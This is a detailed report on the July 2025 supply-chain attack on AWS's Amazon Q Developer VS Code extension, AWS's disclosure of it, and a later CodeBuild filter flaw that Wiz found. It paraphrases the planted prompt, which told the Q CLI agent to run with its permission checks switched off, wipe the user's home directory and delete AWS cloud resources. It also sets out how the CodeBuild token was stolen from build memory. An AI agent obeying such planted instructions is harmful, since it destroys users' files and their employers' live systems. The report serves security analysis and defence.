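# The July 2025 compromise of the Amazon Q Developer extension and AWS's response

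## How a deletion instruction reached a released version of Amazon Q

On 17 July 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released version 1.84.0 of an extension that adds its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The release contained code that an attacker had planted four days earlier to start an AI agent on the user's computer and have it delete the user's files and cloud resources. An error in the planted code stopped the agent from starting, and AWS released a clean version about 31 and a half hours later. This kind of attack, in which an attacker tampers with trusted software before it reaches users, is called a supply-chain attack.

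### The extension and the command-line agent

Amazon Q Developer writes and debugs code and answers programmers' questions in a chat window. Most people used it through an extension, an add-on to their usual code editor. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, put the VS Code extension at 950,000 installs when the news broke, and SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reported just over 964,000. Those figures count every install since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. The claim in Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* that the bad code went out to nearly a million developers is therefore at best a guess. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, the company will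 end support for the editor plugins on 30 April 2027 in favour of Kiro, its newer AI coding environment.

Amazon also offered the Q Developer CLI, an agent that developers run from a terminal. Given a task in ordinary language, it can work with files and run other programs to complete the task. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code the attacker added to the extension called the CLI and gave it a malicious prompt. If a user had the extension but had never installed the CLI, the code would have had nothing to call.

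### Pull requests, builds and tokens

The extension's source code is in a public repository on the website GitHub. The repository stores the code and its full history of recorded changes, called commits. Only accounts with write permission can add commits directly. Anyone else can submit a proposed change, called a pull request, which the repository's owners can merge into the code or reject.

Large projects compile and test their code automatically with a build system, in this case AWS's own CodeBuild. Owners commonly set it to build each pull request as soon as it arrives, so that they can see whether the change breaks anything before they spend time reading it. But building a program usually means running instructions that come with its source code. *CodeBreach*, the security company Wiz's January 2026 account of a later CodeBuild weakness, notes that with most build tools, whoever controls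 the source can run any code they like during the build. A stranger's code may therefore run on the project's build machine before anyone at the project has looked at it.

CodeBuild needs an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository, to fetch code from GitHub and set up triggers for automatic builds. By default, this token was present in the memory of the build environment. Code running there could make a memory dump, a copy of what a running program holds in memory, and extract the token from it. The potential harm depends on the token's permissions. A read-only token for a public repository is of little use to an attacker, since anyone can already read the code, but a token with write permission lets its holder add commits without anyone's approval.

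### From the stolen token to the release

The attack began with a theft of this kind. AWS (2025) confirmed that the attacker had used a CodeBuild memory dump to extract the tokens for two AWS repositories: the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code, which contains the Amazon Q extension's code, and the AWS SDK for .NET. AWS gave no date for the theft.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI agent security company Zenity, reconstructed what happened next from public traces and published his account on his blog, mbgsec (2025), a day after the story broke. His main source was GH Archive, an independent log of public activity on GitHub. Some of the evidence was already gone from the repository, but GitHub keeps a commit even after someone deletes the label that pointed to it, and GH Archive had preserved the identifiers he needed to look up the commits.

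| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The GitHub account lkmanka58 posts an angry complaint about Amazon Q in the repository |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A different account commits a backup file with nothing visibly wrong in it |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An AWS automation account creates a tag in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 commits the payload into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 commits a downloader to the main code |
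| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverts the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |

The attacker kept the payload, the part intended to do the damage, in a file under the tag (a named label for one particular state of the code). The attacker added only a downloader to the main code, in the script that packages the extension for release. When that script ran, the downloader fetched the file and used it to overwrite one of the extension's source files, but only in production builds, the ones AWS ships to customers. A developer who built and tested the extension in the ordinary way would have got a clean copy, and anyone reading the main code would never have come across the prompt.

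Other details also suggest that the attacker was careful. The commit that added the downloader had the same message and author date as a genuine commit from the account that had added the backup file. *The Forensic Trail On GitHub* (McCarthy and Cohen, 2025), a conference talk by two Wiz researchers on investigating attacks of this type, lists cloned commit messages and backdated commits among the signs of a malicious account. In remarks published in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Bargury added that the attacker had studied the build scripts, waited for a Sunday and used the automation account to avoid suspicion. Although 13 July was a Sunday, the claim that the attacker waited for one is a guess.

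Some of the reconstruction is less certain than it appears in the table. Bargury could not establish whether the other account belonged to an innocent developer whose work served as cover. In the archive, the tag appears 29 minutes before the payload it later pointed to, with no commit attached. Bargury wondered whether the tag had started out empty or whether someone had forced it into place. Someone presumably pointed it at the payload afterwards. Commit times are also less reliable than release times, because the computer that makes a commit supplies them, and this attacker had already copied one date from someone else.

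The downloader then stayed in the main code for almost exactly four days. Bargury compared version 1.84.0 with the previous version, 1.83.0, and found the downloader's commit among the changes. AWS's release process had included it with the other changes.

The compromised version, 1.84.0, appeared at 20:29:22 on 17 July and was the newest version until 1.85.0 appeared at 03:58:38 on 19 July, 31 hours and 29 minutes later. That is a little shorter than Quinn's "roughly two days". The interval only roughly measures exposure, because installed copies of 1.84.0 kept the planted code until users updated them.

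Someone at AWS evidently knew of a problem before the clean release. The pull request that removed the downloader came nearly 27 hours after version 1.84.0 was released, and it had three reviewers. Bargury compared it with the pull requests just before and after it and found that having three reviewers was unusual.

Some press coverage has these dates wrong. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that AWS received reports from security researchers on 23 July, started to investigate, and released the clean version the next day. But that version, 1.85.0, had been out for more than four days when the first news story appeared at 14:02 UTC on 23 July. The confusion probably started because AWS published its first security bulletin later that day. The mistake makes the repair look much slower than it was and hides the days when AWS had fixed the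 extension but had not yet told its customers.

### Did AWS merge a malicious pull request?

A simpler account spread most widely, in which someone at AWS looked at the harmful change and approved it. "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged," Quinn wrote on the day the story broke. A week later, *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, said that Amazon had approved the request without spotting the malicious commands in it.

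AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) instead attributes the failure to an "inappropriately scoped" token in the CodeBuild configuration. The attacker used the token to commit the code directly, and the code then went into a release automatically, without anyone having to approve it. On this account, stricter review of pull requests would not have helped, because the harmful code did not arrive in one.

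The attacker's account is closer to AWS's than to Quinn's. The first report, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, drew on a person who claimed responsibility. This person described submitting a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access", then being handed "admin credentials on a silver platter", and inserting the code on 13 July. In this account, the pull request led to the credentials, and the code was added about two weeks later by another route. SC Media's summary moved the pull request to 13 July, which combines the two steps and makes the merge story easier to believe.

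Bargury could not find the late-June request. He searched GH Archive and found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository during June, but this is weak evidence by itself because the "random account" could have had another name. In a follow-up post on mbgsec, he reported that there were no deleted pull requests from June 2025 either. The only June trace he found was outside Amazon's repository. On 13 June, lkmanka58 had created its own repository, named after CodeWhisperer, Amazon's earlier coding assistant, and had experimented there with gaining access to a role in an AWS account. This suggests an interest in Amazon's coding tools a month before the attack, but it has no visible connection with the theft of the token. Both the account and that repository have since disappeared.

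A pull request very probably existed, because the technique AWS describes starts with one. It would have needed only to trigger a build, not to be merged. The Stack explained how an attacker can leave little trace of such a request by adding the harmful commit, letting the automatic build run, and then rewriting the branch's history so that the commit drops out of view. "We still haven't seen the commit that actually got that token out," Bargury told The Stack. McCarthy and Cohen give more general reasons for caution when a search finds nothing, namely that GitHub does not log every event publicly, outside archives have gaps, and attackers and defenders both delete evidence.

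In January 2026, Wiz wrote that the attacker had compromised the extension with a pull request that triggered a build. A shorter entry in its incident database, *AWS CodeBuild vulnerability allows build process secrets extraction*, gives the same sequence, with the attacker stealing credentials and then injecting code. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also has a case study of the incident. PromptRiskDB's copy, *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code*, likewise describes the attacker committing with a GitHub token. None of these accounts identifies or dates the original pull request, and all of them may rely on AWS's bulletins, so they provide little independent confirmation. Still, AWS, the attacker and the outside researchers all describe gaining access and planting the code as separate steps, and the writers who reported a merge offered no evidence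 for one, so the merge story is almost certainly wrong. The date of the theft and the attacker's claim about late June remain unconfirmed.

### What the payload asked for

The payload was a plain-English passage in which the attacker told an AI agent to return the computer to a near-factory state, starting with the user's home directory and skipping hidden directories. The agent was to continue until it finished and log what it deleted. The attacker also told it to find any AWS credentials on the machine and use them to delete the user's cloud resources, including servers, stored data and user accounts. For a professional developer, the cloud deletion could easily have been worse than the local one, since those credentials may give access to an employer's live systems.

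The planted code would have started the Q Developer CLI with its permission checks switched off, so that the agent could use all of its tools without asking the user. Using an agent meant that the attacker did not have to know what was on each machine, because the agent would have found that out. But it was an indirect way to destroy data, since code planted in an extension can delete files itself. The attacker told 404 Media that far more damage had been possible with the same access. Bargury agreed, and thought the attacker could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used these AWS tools.

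### Why it failed

AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error, a mistake in the form of the code that leaves a computer unable to interpret it. The sources differ on how far the code got before the error stopped it. In its bulletin, AWS wrote that the malicious code "was unsuccessful in executing", which suggests that none of it ran. According to the more exact entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the injected code does execute when the extension starts in VS Code, but the syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q Developer CLI. Amazon supplied that entry, so both descriptions come from the company.

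The two statements are consistent if "executing" in the bulletin refers to the deletion. The planted code ran but failed to launch the agent. Wiz likewise wrote that the payload failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". Toulas also mentioned reports that the code had run without doing harm. The MITRE case study overstates what happened when it lists a step in which the extension successfully deploys the agent with the malicious prompt. If the catalogue entry is right, no agent ever received that prompt.

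Amazon's entry is titled "Inert Malicious script" and has a severity score of 5.1 out of 10 (medium). The score reflects what the code could do as shipped. Without the error, the release would have started an unsupervised agent with deletion instructions on any machine where the CLI was installed and ready to use.

The attacker said that the error was deliberate. In statements to 404 Media, which SC Media repeated, the attacker claimed to have wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" as "security theater", with a wiper "designed to be defective as a warning", and to see whether the company would admit the problem publicly. The complaint that lkmanka58 had posted on the morning of 13 July called Amazon Q a useless tool whose functions only printed canned messages. It urged a boycott and did not mention security. The attacker may have held both grievances, but the security concern is on record only after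 the event.

The attacker's claim that the defect was deliberate is still plausible. The attacker was careful enough to copy a commit's details and keep the downloader out of test builds, yet used write access to a widely installed developer tool for something so conspicuous. Bargury found that odd ("you use it to create a scene?"), and The Stack thought the error was probably intentional. But the archive shows the two malicious commits less than 20 minutes apart, and code that runs only in a production build is hard to test beforehand, so a typo could have gone unnoticed. The attacker also had an obvious reason to tell reporters that the code was meant to be harmless. AWS has described the error but has not said whether it was intentional. Either way, the mistake was in the attacker's code, and no Amazon check stopped that code before it reached users.

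## AWS's account of the incident and the fixes it made

AWS had repaired the extension more than four days before the press reported the attack, which is the strongest point in its favour. AWS says it revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, removed the planted code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 so that nobody else could install it. Bargury's timeline on mbgsec confirms the removal and the clean release. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious potentially disk wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that on 18 July AWS also changed its guidelines for managing contributions to the extension. AWS has not published when it revoked the credentials, but says it did so before the clean release. It also says the code harmed no customers, which the syntax error makes likely.

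AWS was less steady in describing what had happened. Its account changed several times within three days of the first news story.

### What AWS told the public between 23 and 25 July

AWS first commented in a spokesperson's statement for 404 Media's story of 23 July. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* quotes the statement at length. The spokesperson said that AWS had stopped "an attempt to exploit a known issue" in two open-source repositories, had "fully mitigated" the issue in both, and had confirmed that no customer resources were affected. Customers did not need to do anything more about the repositories, the spokesperson said, but could install version 1.85 "as an added precaution".

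Quinn, writing in Last Week in AWS the same day, took "known issue" as an admission that AWS had known about the hole and not closed it in time. According to AWS's later wording, researchers first reported that someone could alter the code without approval, and AWS then found the malicious commit during its own investigation. The Stack also reports that AWS discovered the attack while looking into the researchers' report. If events happened in that order, AWS knew of the issue when it cleaned up, but not necessarily when the attacker got in. AWS has not given the date of the researchers' report, which would show whether it knew by then.

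That evening AWS published security bulletin AWS-2025-015. AWS has since changed the text on its site, but a news-feed copy preserves the original. AWS wrote that researchers had reported that "a potentially unapproved code modification was attempted", and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". But the same text listed version 1.84, a public release, as affected, so AWS knew that the modification had gone beyond an attempt. The claim about end-users is defensible only if "affect" means "harm".

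That morning, the AWS spokesperson had offered the update to version 1.85 as an extra precaution. According to SC Media, AWS later told customers that they must update to that version to resolve the issue.

AWS then replaced the text at least twice. AWSInsider and Toulas both quote a middle version, which must have appeared by the afternoon of 25 July, when Toulas published. In it, AWS dropped the word "attempted", said it had identified a code commit "through a deeper forensic analysis", and explained that the code would not have worked because of its formatting. The passages the two outlets quote from this version do not include the claim that no end-users were affected.

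In the current version, dated 25 July at 6 p.m. Pacific time, AWS blamed the "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, which had more permissions than its job required, and acknowledged that "the malicious code was distributed with the extension". It listed the incident in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-8217. It also told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0 from use, including any copies that other developers had adapted. To help companies find those copies, AWS published the file's hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact file.

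iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* pointed out the reversal, from a problem that had touched no end-users to code that had reached their systems automatically. Some of the change probably reflects an investigation that was still learning things. The root cause and the syntax error are the sort of detail that takes time to establish. That 1.84.0 had reached the public with the code inside is not, since AWS had replaced that version on 19 July for exactly this reason. The current page carries a publication date and an update date but no record of what changed, so someone who reads it today will not learn that AWS ever described the incident differently.

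AWS's own page and the feed copy of the original bulletin both date it to 23 July at 6 p.m. Pacific time, about eleven hours after the 404 Media story. SC Media also reported that AWS published it that Wednesday evening, and The Information, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, put the first public advisory on the same evening. AWSInsider gives the date as 19 July, which would mean that AWS warned its customers four days before the press did, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The text it quotes is the middle version, which cannot be older than the original. The writer may have picked up the release date of version 1.85.0. AWSInsider also attributes to the bulletin a claim that the attacker put the deletion prompt into pull requests to two repositories, but none of the surviving texts contains that claim.

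### The weakness in CodeBuild

At the same hour as the final revision, AWS released another bulletin, AWS-2025-016, about the build system, CodeBuild. It describes the technique behind the theft, in which an outsider's pull request starts an automatic build and the submitted code copies the repository's token from the build's memory. AWS said that the issue existed in every region where it offers CodeBuild, and that an attacker could use it to take tokens for code-hosting services such as GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket.

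The attacker took the tokens for both the Toolkit repository, which holds the Amazon Q extension, and the SDK for .NET repository, where AWS reported no planted code. AWS did not explain in either bulletin how far the Toolkit token's permissions extended. Bargury asked in The Stack whether that token worked only on the Toolkit or on all of AWS's GitHub repositories, and he said the weakness had existed well beyond the two repositories AWS named.

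AWS credited the discovery to researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They had demonstrated that the technique worked and reported it through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and delays publication until the vendor has had time to act. So at least the researchers and the attacker had found the same route into CodeBuild by mid-July.

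AWS responded by adding protections against memory dumps to container builds that run in "unprivileged mode", without elevated rights over the machine beneath them. It was frank about how little this could guarantee. A build runs the contributor's code, AWS explained, so that code can reach whatever the build environment can reach. For this reason it "strongly" recommended that customers stop building pull requests from untrusted people automatically, and it offered them three ways to do so:

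- turn off automatic builds altogether;
- exclude pull requests from the events that start a build;
- allow pull request builds only from a list of trusted users.

Public projects that still wanted to automatically test code from outside contributors could run their builds in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, on machines that CodeBuild supplies. AWS advised anyone who had been building untrusted pull requests with a token that had write access to replace the token and search the repository's logs for unusual activity by that token.

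### What CVE-2025-8217 covers

In AWS-2025-016, AWS described the theft of the token, then wrote that it had "assigned CVE-2025-8217 for this" and referred readers to the bulletin about the extension. "This" could mean the CodeBuild weakness or the attack that exploited it. The Stack took it to mean the weakness and wrote that the Chinese researchers had reported CVE-2025-8217 to AWS.

The catalogue entry, which GCVE reproduces, covers only version 1.84.0 of the extension. Amazon classed the problem as embedded malicious code, a category for software that someone has tampered with, and gave upgrading to 1.85.0 as the remedy. The entry does not mention CodeBuild. It links to the extension's bulletin, an advisory in the extension's repository and the clean release, but not to AWS-2025-016. Amazon reserved the entry's number on 25 July, about three hours before it published the two texts, and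 the entry went public on 30 July.

CVE-2025-8217 identifies the bad release, version 1.84.0. Companies use CVE numbers to search their systems for known problems. A search for this one can find a developer who still has that version, but it will not find a CodeBuild project that exposes a powerful token to untrusted code. AWS gave that weakness no separate CVE number in AWS-2025-016.

### Wiz's takeover of the JavaScript SDK repository

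On 31 July AWS published *Implementing Defense-in-Depth Security for AWS CodeBuild Pipelines*, a guide that gathered its existing advice. The guide is based on what AWS calls the shared responsibility model, in which AWS secures the CodeBuild infrastructure and customers secure their own settings, permissions and the code they run on it. In the guide, AWS advises customers to keep test builds separate from release builds and to give any build that handles outsiders' code a token that can read the source and post build results but cannot change the code. The guide also includes sample filters for restricting builds to trusted GitHub accounts.

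AWS is a CodeBuild customer too, and within weeks it turned out that some of its own projects did not meet this standard. Researchers at Wiz had read about the Amazon Q attack and wondered whether organisations were using the filters correctly. They looked for repositories whose CodeBuild settings were open to public view. Wiz found seven that belonged to AWS, of which four were active and built pull requests:

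- the AWS SDK for JavaScript, a library for programs that use AWS services;
- AWS Libcrypto, a cryptographic library;
- the Amazon Corretto Crypto Provider, which supplies cryptography to Java programs;
- the Registry of Open Data on AWS, a catalogue of public datasets.

All four had a filter meant to limit builds to approved maintainers, one of the three measures AWS had recommended in July. The filter listed the maintainers by GitHub ID number. CodeBuild treats this list as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Unless it starts with ^ and ends with $, such a pattern matches any text that contains it. AWS's staff had left out both marks, so if an approved maintainer had the ID 123456, the filter would also have accepted a stranger with the ID 226123456. The sample filters in AWS's guide have both marks in the right places, but no note explains why they matter.

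To exploit the mistake, Wiz needed a new GitHub account whose ID contained a maintainer's ID. GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, and the approved maintainers had joined early enough to have IDs of six or seven digits. A given six-digit sequence appears at the end of one in every million nine-digit IDs. Wiz estimated that GitHub issues about 200,000 IDs a day, so a suitable one would become available roughly every five days. Claiming it before someone else did was difficult because about two new users joined every second.

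Wiz found that registering an app with GitHub also creates a bot account, which can submit pull requests, and that it could prepare many registrations in advance and complete them at the same moment. It tracked the current account number by creating GitHub organisations, which are numbered in the same sequence, and deleting them immediately. When the count came within about 100 of the number it wanted, Wiz completed 200 registrations at once and got that number. (ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could’ve caused supply chain chaos* says the researchers made thousands of bot accounts, which does not match Wiz's own description.) Wiz reports that the method worked for each of the four repositories, although it took over only one, the JavaScript SDK.

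The bot submitted a pull request there that fixed a genuine problem. The request also added a dependency on an outside package that contained the code to steal the credentials. CodeBuild accepted the bot as a maintainer and started the build, which downloaded and ran the package. The package then dumped the memory of a process and recovered a GitHub token from it. AWS had added protection against this kind of theft in July, after the Amazon Q attack, but the protection did not cover that process.

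The token belonged to the automation account that publishes new versions of the SDK, and it had broad rights over the account's repositories. Wiz used it to invite one of its own users as an administrator. With that access, Wiz could have pushed code directly to the main branch and approved any pull request. The token also gave administrator rights over several related repositories, three of them private. Wiz stopped there and told AWS on 25 August, less than four weeks after AWS had advised customers to use tokens that cannot change code.

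The possible damage was much greater than in July. AWS releases the JavaScript SDK weekly, and Wiz estimated that 66% of cloud environments include it. The AWS Console, where customers manage their accounts, also uses it, so a malicious release could have reached the pages where customers enter their credentials. The administrator access was real, and AWS has not disputed it, but the assessment of the possible damage is Wiz's own, and a security company benefits from a dramatic finding.

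Wiz's success showed that the July repair was narrower than the spokesperson's statement might have suggested. The statement that the issue was fully mitigated "in both repositories" was accurate, because AWS had replaced the stolen credentials and removed the code. But in at least one other AWS repository, a stranger's code could still run alongside a token with far too many permissions, and the same filter mistake left three more repositories open to attack. Wiz did not test the theft on those three, but it concluded that an attacker could have obtained the credentials of two more automation accounts and one AWS employee's personal account. Neither July bulletin mentions a check of AWS's other projects for unsafe settings. Such a check might well have missed this fault, because the filters looked correct at a glance, and Wiz itself at first thought it had found no way in. A review of token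 permissions would have been more likely to catch the problem.

### The second repair and the approval gate

AWS met Wiz on the day of the report. By 27 August it had corrected the filters and revoked the stolen token. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, told the trade publication CRN that this speed was "really impressive for an organization of this size". In September AWS extended the memory protection in CodeBuild to cover the process it had missed. Wiz welcomed the change but considered it incomplete, because the credentials are still in the build's memory and an attacker who gains higher privileges on the Linux machine can get around the protection.

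Wiz therefore placed more emphasis on a build gate, which holds an automatic build until a trusted person approves it. AWS's *Pull request comment approval* describes the gate that CodeBuild now has. When someone without a trusted role submits a pull request, CodeBuild marks the build as failed and waits. A trusted contributor has to read the change and post a comment containing the identifier of the latest commit. CodeBuild runs the build only after checking that this person is allowed to approve it. Because the comment identifies a particular commit, a stranger cannot get harmless code approved and then replace it with something else. By default, anyone with write access or higher can approve a build.

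AWS dates the gate to 7 August 2025 in the change history of its CodeBuild manual, eighteen days before Wiz made its report. Several accounts nonetheless present the gate as part of AWS's response to Wiz. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, lists it among the hardening measures that followed the August report. It is more likely a response to the July attack, or something AWS was already building, and AWS deserves credit for shipping it within three weeks of the clean release.

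However, the gate is on by default only for new projects, so owners of older ones have to switch it on. Wiz does not give the date of its test build. If the build ran after 7 August, AWS already had a tool that would have stopped it but had not applied that tool to one of its most widely used libraries. Even with the gate on, the reviewer would have had to be suspicious of a new dependency in a request that fixed a real fault.

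AWS and Wiz published their accounts on 15 January 2026. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), AWS described the faults as "project-specific misconfigurations" and "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". It said it had replaced credentials, checked all its other open-source repositories for the same mistake, and found no evidence in the logs that anyone else had exploited it. AWS also said that no inappropriate code had entered any of the repositories. The wording of this bulletin also differs between versions. In a feed copy, AWS wrote that the researchers had shown "the potential" to commit inappropriate code through an empty commit, but on its own site it now writes that they demonstrated "access" to do so.

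AWS is right about the filters. Each project's staff write their own, and CodeBuild applied these four as written. ITPro reports that Wiz also accepted that the flaw was not service-wide. But the faulty filter only got Wiz's code into the build. The code could then read the token because of a gap in the July protection, which was part of CodeBuild and not of any one project. AWS closed the gap in September by changing the service. It comes close to acknowledging this in the same bulletin when it lists "further protections of build processes" that hold credentials in memory among its remedies. AWS told customers that they did not need to act, although it also stressed the importance of checking that their own filters admit only the accounts on the list. Wiz warned more directly that any CodeBuild customer who writes a filter by hand can leave out the same two characters.

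## The complaint that AWS told customers too late and too little

AWS fixed the extension and withdrew version 1.84.0 without telling the people who had installed it. In Last Week in AWS on 23 July, Quinn complained of "No changelog note. No security advisory. No CVE." He said he had learned of the attack from the technology press when AWS should have told him, and that the company had hoped nobody would notice. Jacobs, in *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users*, reported that other developers and security experts had criticised the silence.

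The attacker had told 404 Media that the aim was to see whether Amazon would own up. The Information concluded that, if so, "AWS failed the test." It quoted an unnamed former AWS manager who said the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code. Quinn reached much the same view after several conversations with AWS. In his next weekly Last Week in AWS newsletter, *In the Bleak Theater of the Cloud*, he praised the company's security teams but called its handling of the public side "by far the worst part of the entire debacle".

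### Nearly five days between the fix and the notice

AWS dates its first bulletin to 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July (01:00 UTC on 24 July). The clean release had come out about four days and 21 hours earlier, at 03:58 UTC on 19 July.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the clean release |
|---|---|---|
| AWS releases version 1.85.0 | 19 July, 03:58 | – |
| 404 Media publishes its story | 23 July, 14:02 | 4 days 10 hours |
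| AWS publishes its first bulletin | 24 July, 01:00 | 4 days 21 hours |
| AWS revises the bulletin and discloses the CodeBuild weakness | 26 July, 01:00 | 6 days 21 hours |
| The CVE entry becomes public | 30 July, 00:34 | 10 days 21 hours |

The bulletin followed the news story by 11 hours. Someone who installed 1.84.0 as soon as it appeared went more than six days without a warning from AWS. A weekend accounts for part of the gap, because AWS put out the clean release on a Friday evening, Seattle time, but it then waited through Monday, Tuesday and most of Wednesday.

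The Information pointed out that an earlier notice would have let customers scan their computers at once for signs of trouble. They could have looked for copies of version 1.84.0 and for the log file in which the payload told the agent to list its deletions. They would have found no damage, because the syntax error had stopped the agent from starting. AWS may not have known that on 19 July, since its first bulletin does not mention the error. If AWS did know, it could have published a reassuring notice straight away, and if it did not, it stayed silent while unsure that its customers were safe.

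AWS's spokespeople would not explain the delay on the record. One possible reason, inferred from the dates and not claimed by AWS, is that the weakness in CodeBuild was still secret. The Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers had reported it through coordinated disclosure, and AWS described it publicly only on 25 July, Pacific time. Until then, other CodeBuild customers who automatically built strangers' pull requests were open to the same theft, and a full explanation on 19 July would have shown more attackers how to do it. Even a short notice carried some risk. Once Bargury knew there had been an attack, he reconstructed most of it in a day, and he wrote on mbgsec that AWS's later account of the CodeBuild theft confirmed his suspicion.

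That is a fair reason for AWS to have kept quiet about CodeBuild for a week, but not about the extension. In its first bulletin, AWS warned customers about version 1.84 without mentioning CodeBuild, and every repair it listed was complete by 19 July. It could have published nearly the same text alongside the clean release.

The weakness was also less secret than it would have to be for the argument to hold. The attacker already knew the technique. The Stack adds that Chinese law requires security researchers to report any vulnerability they find to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. If the researchers complied, the ministry knew of the weakness well before most of AWS's customers did.

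Five days is not long by the standard of AWS's other bulletins. According to SC Media, AWS learned on 20 April 2026 of a flaw that let a malicious project run commands through the Amazon Q extension, and it released a patch on 12 May. AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), came out on 23 June, six weeks after the patch. But attackers may not yet know about an ordinary flaw, and delaying the bulletin gives customers time to update before they do. In July 2025 the attacker had written the malicious code in version 1.84.0 and already knew about it, so the five-day delay kept only customers uninformed.

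AWS was slow to address problems publicly on at least one other occasion. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin about prompt injection (getting an AI system to follow instructions its user did not intend it to receive), opens by acknowledging blog posts that had already described the problems.

### Did AWS act only because a reporter asked?

Quinn also accused Amazon of learning of the attack "not because of internal monitoring, but again, because a reporter asked questions". He said the company pulled the bad version only after that.

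This is unlikely, because AWS removed the downloader more than four and a half days before 404 Media published its story. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* treats the change to the contribution guidelines, made five days after the attacker planted the code, as a sign that AWS was already dealing with the breach. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* gives the opposite impression because it repeats Toulas's mistake of dating the clean release to 24 July, the day after 404 Media's story.

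The dates do not settle the matter, though, because reporters normally contact a company before they publish, and it is not public when 404 Media first contacted Amazon. A call on 18 July would fit both Quinn's version and the timeline. However, AWS says a report from security researchers started its investigation, and it thanked their institute by name, which would be reckless to invent.

According to Bargury's timeline on mbgsec, lkmanka58 posted a cryptic complaint in Turkish on GitHub's community forum on 21 July, two days after the clean release. It mentioned "invisible errors" in a remote repository and promised to post evidence there soon. This may mean that the attacker had not yet found a reporter, but the post is too cryptic to rule out that they had already been talking to one for days.

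Quinn was right that Amazon did not learn of the downloader from its own monitoring, which had missed it for five days. In its first bulletin, AWS wrote that it acted "once we were made aware of this issue", which means that someone outside told it.

His charge also fits the public notice much better than it fits the repair. AWS had said nothing for more than four days and then published a bulletin within hours of the story. It may have been planning to announce everything together on 25 July, when the CodeBuild bulletin was ready, and 404 Media's story may have made it publish early. This is a guess, but it would explain why the first text had so little detail and why AWS had to replace it so quickly.

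AWS addressed the complaint about the missing CVE by assigning a number two days after Quinn wrote. But companies that rely on the CVE catalogue to find bad software on their machines had to wait for the public entry, which GCVE dates to nearly eleven days after the fix.

### The claim that no customers were affected

On 23 July, AWS's spokesperson said, "No customer resources were impacted." Quinn asked how the company could know. The agent's log of deletions would have existed only on the user's own computer. He argued that AWS would have had to search the temporary folders of every machine that ran the release to be sure nothing had happened, and it had no means of doing so. He concluded that AWS was assuming either that nobody had run the malicious version or that the hacker was bluffing.

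The question was a good one because AWS had not yet given any basis for its claim. AWS gave its basis two days later, when it wrote that its security staff had "inspected the code" and found that the syntax error prevented it from changing anything in customers' environments.

For this payload, reading the code is better evidence than Quinn allows. Everyone who installed 1.84.0 from the marketplace should have received the same planted code. If a mistake in that code stops it from calling the agent on one laptop, it will do so on all of them, and nobody needs to search the laptops. This assumes that AWS read the code correctly and that the failure doesn't vary with the user's operating system or settings. Outsiders can test both assumptions, because Bargury found the malicious commit still readable on GitHub and AWS published the hash that identifies the released file. Neither Quinn nor Bargury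 named anyone who had lost data.

AWS could also see more than Quinn suggested. Deleting a customer's servers or stored data requires sending commands to AWS's systems, where the company can look for them. But the agent would have used the customer's credentials, so its commands might have been hard to tell from ordinary ones. AWS has not said whether it looked for such commands.

The word "impacted" also needs care, because the planted code ran on customers' computers, as Amazon's catalogue entry acknowledges. Amazon scored the problem as having no effect on the confidentiality or availability of the user's system but a low effect on its integrity, the category for unauthorised changes. So the spokesperson's sentence holds only for files and cloud resources. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated exploitation as "none" on the day the entry went public, but it had probably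 seen little beyond Amazon's description.

Inspecting one payload cannot show what else the attacker did with the access. According to Bargury, the stolen Toolkit token also gave control over AWS's other tools for code editors, and iTnews noted that someone with such access could have planted a program to steal information. Bargury asked in The Stack whether AWS had "silently fixed" or missed other attacks, but gave no example. He also said he was seeing GitHub users carry out reconnaissance, but the article doesn't give enough detail to judge this claim.

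To rule out other tampering, AWS would have had to check everything published from both repositories between the theft of the tokens and their replacement. It would have had to examine the finished releases as well as the source code, because this attacker's payload entered the extension only at packaging. Nobody outside AWS knows when the theft happened, or therefore how many earlier releases need checking.

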